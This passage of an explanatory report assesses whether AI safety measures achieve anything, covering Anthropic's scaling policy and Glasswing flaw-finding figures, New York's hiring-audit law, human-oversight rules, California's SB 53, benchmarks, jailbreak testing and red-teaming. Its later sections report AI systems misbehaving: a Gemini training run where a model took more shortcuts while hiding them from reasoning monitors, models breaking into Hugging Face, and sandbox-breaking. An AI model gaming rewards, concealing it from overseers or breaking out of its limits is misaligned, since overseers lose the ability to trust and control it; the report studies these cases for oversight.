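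Critics objected to the broken promise as well as to the new policy. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, concedes that people could easily have believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One person replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If other companies and governments relied on that impression, the change may cause harm beyond Anthropic's own models.

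The new policy requires Anthropic to keep a public list of safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Some of the goals are outputs. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. An outside reviewer will check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review will not cover "substantive outcomes", so a favorable result could not show that the procedures had made anyone safer.

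### Glasswing: finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has a more detailed record, because the company tracks some of the flaws it finds from discovery to repair. The project began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

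Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of the open-source flaws in September for the security firm VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He examined it again in November, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table compares the two reviews. The November figure for flaws reported but not fixed comes from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

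| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In about two months, Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 more possible flaws and 15 more repairs. A press release that mentioned only the first number would greatly overstate progress. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, excluding duplicates and those withdrawn. Dividing all 217 repairs by all 37,966 possible flaws gives 0.6%, but that figure is misleading too, because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them.

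The true number of repairs is probably higher than the ledger shows. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 flaws patched, more than twice the number in its ledger. Garrity took the mismatch as a sign of poor record-keeping. Anthropic had explained in May that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, which makes repairs easy to undercount. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. It argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

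Companies that own their code seem to fix it much faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22. Anthropic said the number was low because most of the reports were recent, some repairs were hard to detect, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The recency of the reports has become a less convincing explanation, since the ledger recorded few new repairs between September and November.

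Checking possible flaws is a bottleneck too. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service scans projects whose maintainers sign up for it. VulnCheck argues that the service shifts the work of checking to maintainers, and reports that those of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

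### Why slow repair does not make finding flaws useless

Criminals could discover a flaw even if Anthropic never found it. A repair that takes eight months would prevent an attack if they would have needed a year to discover the flaw, but would come too late if they would have needed only three months. Anthropic expects other companies to develop similar models soon, so it wants defenders to start before attackers have the same tools. This head start matters more if attackers are about to catch up, provided maintainers can use it.

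Finding more flaws can also help when maintainers cannot fix any more than before. Suppose maintainers can fix ten flaws a month, and each flaw they already know about would cause 1 unit of harm on average. A scan then finds 100 more flaws with the same average, but ten of these would cause 5 units each. If the maintainers can reliably identify those ten from the reports, they can prevent 50 units of harm a month instead of 10. Even if they spend half their time checking reports, they can fix five of the worst flaws and prevent 25 units. But if they spend that time and still cannot tell which flaws are worst, they will fix five at random and prevent 5 units on average, half as much as they would have without the scan.

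The value of Glasswing therefore depends heavily on how well its reports identify dangerous flaws, and the evidence on that is mixed. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as high or critical by May. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved one of those two ratings. Garrity later found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Because Claude rated nearly all of these flaws as urgent, its ratings do little to help people decide what to fix first.

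Automatic repair may not remove the bottleneck soon. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well two leading AI models could repair six serious and complex software flaws under various conditions. The models seldom removed every known way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the software behaved. Six difficult cases cannot establish how models perform on ordinary flaws, but the results are a reason to keep skilled people involved.

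The ledger also cannot show how many attacks the repairs prevented. VulnCheck identified 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalog of software flaws, and found that attackers had exploited two of those flaws. This could mean most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that Glasswing got most of them fixed in time. Some repairs would have happened without Glasswing, since maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic could learn more by scanning similar projects in random order and comparing attacks on those it scanned early with attacks on those it had not yet scanned.

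### What safety funders count

Funders have to trace more steps between their work and its effect on risk than Anthropic does with Glasswing. A grant may pay for a course, the course may lead someone to become a researcher, and the researcher may develop a safeguard that a company adopts years later. Training programs such as MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, can readily count participants, jobs, papers and favorable survey answers. These counts are useful for managing a program, but they all measure early steps in this process.

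Suppose 40 of the 50 people who complete a program soon work in AI safety, but so do 30 of 50 equally promising applicants it turned away. The program then added closer to ten researchers than 40. If employers had only a fixed number of jobs to offer, it might have added none, though employers might have hired better researchers. A program can estimate how many participants would have found such work anyway by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, or by choosing at random among applicants it considers equally good and tracking those not chosen.

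One evaluation did try to estimate a program's counterfactual effect. In 2024, the consultancy Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp, in which teams of newcomers work on research projects. It estimated from a survey and participants' later careers that 5% to 10% of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. This is far more informative than a count of graduates, but the camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. The cost of training is also small compared with years of a researcher's salary, so even a cheap program is good value only if the research turns out to be useful.

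Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is one of the largest private funders of AI safety. In its review of 2024, it concluded that it had expanded its support for technical safety research too slowly. This judgment about missed opportunities doesn't show what the extra grants would have achieved, but it is some evidence against the idea that safety funders generally spend money just to be doing something.

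### Research or advocacy

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argued that funders should move money from AI policy research to advocacy, because a good proposal achieves nothing until somebody persuades legislators to adopt it. His group was seeking donations at the time, so it stood to gain from such a shift.

Both sides can find support in Anthropic's explanation of its new policy. If no company can maintain strong safeguards while its competitors go without them, more research will not solve the problem, and somebody has to persuade governments to act. But if tests can't establish whether a model is dangerous, a law that relies on them will have the same weakness, and researchers have to improve the tests first.

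Whether research or advocacy is the better grant depends on whether a safeguard is less likely to work or to be adopted if it works. Suppose a safeguard has a 10% chance of working and, if it works, a 20% chance of adoption, so its overall chance of helping is 2%. A research grant that raises the chance of working by ten percentage points brings the total to 4%, while an advocacy grant that raises the chance of adoption by the same amount brings it to 3%, so research is the better choice. For a safeguard with a 60% chance of working and a 5% chance of adoption, the overall chance is 3%. The research grant would raise it to 3.5% and the advocacy grant to 9%. The same funder could therefore sensibly pay for research on one problem and advocacy on another.

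Advocates also have trouble demonstrating results. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of them had answered the latest survey. This suggests that companies care about their grades, but it does not establish that they have made their models safer, and the reviewers found that leading companies had retreated from earlier commitments. The Midas Project can cite OpenAI's promise to clarify its framework, but clearer wording could make the requirement stronger or weaker.

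### When safety work adds to the danger

Safety research can increase risk if it makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it makes models better at following instructions. Critics argue that it also made chatbots commercially successful and intensified competition between AI companies. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, argued in 2023 that the method had accelerated AI progress only modestly and that the work had been worthwhile on balance.

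Suppose a safety method cuts the chance that any one AI system causes a disaster by 20%, but also leads companies to deploy 30% more such systems. Total risk rises by about 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04. If companies would have deployed 25% more systems anyway, the method causes only a small part of the growth and leaves risk about 17% lower than it would otherwise have been. The disagreement is therefore largely about what companies would have done without the research, which a list of published papers cannot show.

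Glasswing has a similar problem, because a model that finds flaws for defenders could also find them for attackers, and a leaked list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals. Anthropic acknowledges that a period when flaws are found quickly but repaired slowly brings new risks. It initially withheld the model from general release for this reason, which reduced the danger from its own model but could not stop competitors from building others.

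### What the records reveal about motives

None of these public records shows that a company or funder chose a measure because it would look good. They are poor evidence on this question because people wrote them knowing outsiders would read them.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account is evidence of a commercial incentive to find less danger, and so to do less. That is almost the opposite of action bias, although it could still lead a company to keep an impressive policy while avoiding the findings that would trigger it.

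OpenAI's pause in training is harder to dismiss as a mere show of concern, because it was expensive. But the company announced it about a month after the break-in became public, when it had new reasons both to fear its models and to reassure everyone else. Outsiders can't tell from the decision which reason mattered more.

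## What AI laws changed in practice

A company decides what to publish about its safety work unless a law requires more. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of any automated tool they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. Several groups have checked the law's results. The law is about discrimination rather than catastrophe, but a law on dangerous AI models could go wrong in the same ways.

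### Who has to commission an audit

The law applies when software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines this as an employer relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

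Suppose an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and experience 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit. If the score's weight rises to 41% and the interview's falls to 39%, the law applies. Applicants cannot see these weights, and many employers have probably never written any down. Each employer therefore judges for itself whether the law covers it, and two employers with identical software can reach different conclusions.

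The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

### Few employers published audits

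New York City began enforcing the law in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). The researchers confirmed 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues found no audit on the websites of about 95% of the employers they checked, but those employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not use an automated hiring tool, may have judged themselves exempt, may have ignored the law, or may have hidden the audit well. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not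 apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

Publishing an audit can also be risky, because people who sue for discrimination can use a bad result as evidence. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for audits and then not posted them. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that put its chance of paying the full amount at 1% would expect to lose about $5,500 a year by not publishing, which could be much less than the expected cost of a lawsuit.

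Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. Wright and colleagues' reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

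Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports they had found for 2023, although employers must renew the audit every year if they keep using the tool.

### The city caught few violations

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces New York City's AI hiring law, relied mainly on complaints. It received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement over that period and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

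Lost calls probably explain only a small part of why there were so few complaints. If three-quarters of real complaints had also been lost, the two received would mean that people had tried to make about eight. More likely, few applicants complained because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had.

The department also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Nobody has ruled on these, but if all 17 were violations, the department found about 6% of them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore missed employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations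 would be.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a department that waits for complaints would see little evidence even if violations were common. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

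### An audit need not reduce discrimination

Perfect compliance with Local Law 144 would not guarantee fairer hiring. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's guidance for employers, explains that the law requires no particular action after a bad audit result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

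The ratios may be misleading. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits were missing data on some applicants' race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants advance, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not give their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the true ratio would be 0.6. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the rest.

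The rules allow audits to use test data instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of audit reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which in a large sample will produce similar results for every group, however biased the tool is.

Auditors may also combine data from different jobs and employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between a ratio for all jobs together and a ratio for each position. The invented example below shows why the distinction matters.

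| Job | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Office manager | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs combined | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

A yearly audit can also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening changes direction between generations of language models. An employer whose vendor switches models in March may still be displaying an audit of the old model in December.

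A lawyer told Columbia News Service that the law had led some employers to give up AI tools they had been using (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). Whether this reduced discrimination depends on what replaced the tools. Recruiters who go back to alumni networks and word of mouth may hire from a narrower group than they did with the software. Nobody has measured whether the law raised or lowered discrimination in the city.

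Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book about hiring algorithms, told the same outlet that "it looks like we're regulating AI" even though few companies comply. Her remark describes the effect of what McConnell calls a placebo policy, but it does not show that the city council wanted one. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of an automated tool, so the law's sponsors may have wanted a stronger law and failed to get one.

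### Rules that a human must oversee the decision

An employer in New York can avoid the audit by giving a person's judgment at least as much weight as the software's score. Many other laws treat human involvement as a safeguard. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts important decisions that are based solely on automated processing.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. Green also argued that these policies can give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms, and can shift blame from the people who chose the system to the employee who reviews its output.

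Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors corrects 10. If she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to 59. She would have to catch more than 38% of the tool's errors to reduce the total, and a law that only requires a reviewer doesn't ensure that she can.

Newer experiments suggest she might not. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

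| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

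In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested human oversight in hiring by asking 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favored one race, participants favored the same race in up to 90% of cases. They were not hiring for their own companies and might have taken more care with real jobs. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a biased tool needs less scrutiny when a person makes the final choice.

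Oversight is sometimes useful. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI. A rule that requires human review may therefore work well where reviewers have information the system lacks, and badly where the system is usually right and its errors are hard to spot. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

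Governments have made a similar promise about weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Without published terms, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds would satisfy the agreement.

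### What California's SB 53 has produced so far

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The largest companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of new models when they release them. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

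So far, the transparency rules have mainly produced documents, and they are only partly responsible for these, since many companies already had safety frameworks before the law took effect. The larger change is that a company can now break the law by breaking its own framework. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex relied on this rule. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest AI companies. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

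Companies file incident reports confidentially, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027. The public therefore cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether the state has done anything in response. A high number in the first summary could mean that AI has become more dangerous or that companies are reporting diligently.

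The summary may also omit events people would expect it to include. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI disclosed it publicly, but that alone does not show that the law worked.

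Rules like these are one response to the evidence dilemma, but one year is too short to tell whether the state will use the reports to find weak safeguards.

### Bills in Congress and votes on data centers

The federal AI bills pending in December 2026 have no results to judge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress could change any of them substantially before a vote. Most measures in one proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, evidence about its effects would not begin to arrive until mid-2028.

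Two of the bills could avoid some of the weaknesses of Local Law 144. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the government would not have to wait for a complaint. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see what a company might leave out of a report. Both bills would still depend on tests that can detect the danger.

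On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Capital B reported that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Preventing an AI catastrophe was not the main purpose of these votes, so it would be a mistake to call them a failed attempt to do so.

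The right test is whether bills, water use and pollution end up lower than they would have been with the data center. Researchers could compare towns that blocked a data center with similar towns that did not. They would also have to count what the blocking towns gave up, such as tax revenue and construction jobs. A company may build in the next county instead, which may leave the first town with cleaner air but the region no better off. Electricity prices may still rise in both places if they share a power grid. These effects will take years to measure, because many of the blocked projects would not have opened yet.

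### Can a weak first law lead to a stronger one?

Supporters of weak laws often reply that a first law doesn't have to achieve much, because it gives regulators experience, reveals gaps and makes the next law easier to write. On this view, three years is too soon to judge Local Law 144.

Much of the scrutiny of New York's law would have been impossible without the audits it led employers to publish. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union collected the audits, and the city used their lists to choose the 32 companies it reviewed. The Comptroller then showed how much the city had missed. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office that would handle complaints and recommend enforcement.

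The department that enforces Local Law 144 has also gained money, staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports this growth and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. It attributes the change to a new mayor and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The department enforces many other consumer and labor laws, so it might have grown just as much without this law.

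The city has been quicker to gather information than to impose new limits on employers. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect workers, but only city employees. In Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a spokesperson responded to a state audit of the city's own AI use by saying that the latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could reflect better reporting, wider use of AI or both. Won's proposed office could help more applicants complain, but its listed duties would not stop employers from judging themselves exempt or from keeping a tool after a bad audit.

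American drug regulation is a clearer case of a weak law preparing the way for a strong one. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated and mislabeled drugs but did not require companies to show that a drug was safe. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The agency sent out almost all its inspectors and chemists and recovered most of the 240 gallons the company had made. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

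The weak 1906 law helped by giving the government trained inspectors, who probably saved many lives, and officials who understood the law's gaps and had been asking for a better one since 1933. Still, the stronger law came only after 32 years and a mass poisoning. Congress might have acted after such a disaster even without the 1906 law, but it would have had no experienced agency to carry out the new rules.

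A weak law can also delay a strong one. Voters who think the government has dealt with a problem may stop demanding more, as Ho's suggestion that people who support one policy feel less need for another would predict. Companies that have built their compliance systems around the first law may also lobby to keep it. A legislature can reduce the danger by giving the first law an expiry date or requiring a review of whether the harm has fallen. Local Law 144 would have been easier to improve if, from the start, the city had kept a public register of audits and recorded which employers had declared themselves exempt and why.

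## Measurements of AI safety tests and safeguards

Laws and company policies on dangerous AI rely on tests, so they can reduce risk only if the tests measure safety. Researchers can check this by comparing models, training runs or safeguards to see whether better scores come with better behavior. They can repeat these experiments many times, which is rarely possible with laws.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measured capability

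AI developers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that their models are becoming safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked whether these scores rise simply because models are becoming more capable in general. If they do, a company can present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

They first collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, so a single number can capture most of the differences between them. Ren and colleagues calculated it with principal component analysis. This method converts each score zⱼ to standard deviations above or below the average for that test, and then gives each model a weighted sum:

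Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

The weights make this sum vary as much as possible between models, subject to their squares adding up to 1. With only two tests, on which the same models tend to do well, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both tests would have a capability score of about 1.41.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark, the correlation is 0.9. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, it is 0.3.

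Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' capability and with the computing power used to train them. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether it can predict people's moral judgments. Scores on tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety rules) did not rise reliably with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

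A benchmark that correlates closely with capability can still be useful. A more capable model that repeats fewer medical myths may do less harm, and a hospital choosing between models should take that into account. But the improvement might have happened without any safety work, so it is weak evidence that a safety program achieved anything. Comparing models of similar capability would be more informative. Suppose a company's new model scores 75% on a truthfulness test, up from 60%, and other companies' models typically gain 12 points from the same increase in capability. Only three of the 15 points then need another explanation, such as the company's safety work. This comparison would underestimate the value of safety work if safety work had also contributed to the other models' gains.

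A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a safety benchmark is good. Scores assigned by coin toss would be unrelated to capability, but they wouldn't measure safety. Correlations can also change. When researchers introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, larger models generally did worse on it.

The study shows that companies could easily mislead people with these benchmarks, but not that any company intended to.

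### Measuring how hard a safeguard is to defeat

More recently, AISI measured how long skilled testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The testers still found some way around the safeguards of every system.

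This is better evidence of stronger safeguards than most benchmark scores are, because it measures an obstacle that a criminal would face. But making jailbreaks take 40 times longer to find may not reduce misuse 40-fold. If someone spends 400 minutes finding a jailbreak instead of 10 and then posts it online, other people can copy it in a minute until the company blocks it. The extra difficulty helps most if companies can detect and fix new jailbreaks before they spread.

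The number of requests that a safeguard blocks is harder to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. The company said that the safeguards were as robust as before, which is possible if the old filters blocked many harmless requests. Suppose the old filters blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the new ones block 450. The count would be the same whether those 450 included all 50 dangerous requests or only 25. In the first case, fewer harmless requests would be blocked, with no loss of safety. In the second, the new filters would miss 25 dangerous requests that the old ones caught. If the old filters already missed 25, twice as many people might now get dangerous help.

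### What a red-teaming exercise has to specify

In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. The practice developed from military war games and cybersecurity. Few AI researchers knew of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

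Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined recent red-teaming exercises and the research literature. They found that red-teaming's meaning and its possible role in regulation were unclear. They thought companies might use it effectively in private, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to security theater. They mainly criticized the claims people make for red-teaming, and they offered questions to help organizers plan better exercises.

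When a company says only that experts red-teamed its model, the testing could have been an afternoon with five volunteers or six months with specialists who had full access. To judge the result, readers need to know which version of the model the testers attacked, which safeguards were on and what would have counted as a failure. They also need to know the testers' skills, access and time, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Like covert tests at airports, red-teaming reduces risk only if somebody fixes the weaknesses it finds, so a useful report also describes the fixes and whether they withstood another attack.

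The number of attempts matters even when all of them fail. Suppose testers try 300 times to get an AI model to help with a crime and never succeed. If the attempts were independent and resembled real ones, the true success rate is probably below 1%. But at a rate of 1%, about 10,000 out of a million similar requests would succeed, which might be tolerable for minor fraud but disastrous for biological weapons. If the testers all tried variations on one idea, their 300 failures would be little evidence about other methods.

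The exercise also has to cover the right system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes current practice for concentrating on technical flaws in models. Microsoft's red team, whose experience is described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), tries to imitate real attacks on complete products. In one case, the weakness was an outdated component in a video-processing application, which testers would have missed if they had only prompted the model. The team acknowledges reasonable skepticism about how well current red-teaming works. Its case studies show that testers can find real flaws, but ruling out probative blindness would require an estimate of how many they miss.

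### Fewer admissions and more shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which this reasoning came to look better while the model's behavior got worse. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning. A model takes a shortcut when it earns a reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes a test but does not do what the user asked.

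Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61%. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The table combines these figures, with the number of shortcuts set to 100 at the start and assumed to have risen in line with the features Google measured.

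| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 | +310% |

The model was taking more shortcuts, including about four times as many that it didn't mention in its reasoning. A developer who counted suspicious words would have missed this and thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. A developer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would also have missed it and seen a small improvement.

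Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. The rate at which shortcuts were mentioned stayed about the same throughout that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, because rewarding results can encourage shortcuts on its own. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

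The penalty was an accident, so Google cannot have intended the misleading appearance. Google gave the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Under that policy, more bad behavior appears in the reasoning, but developers have a better chance of noticing it.

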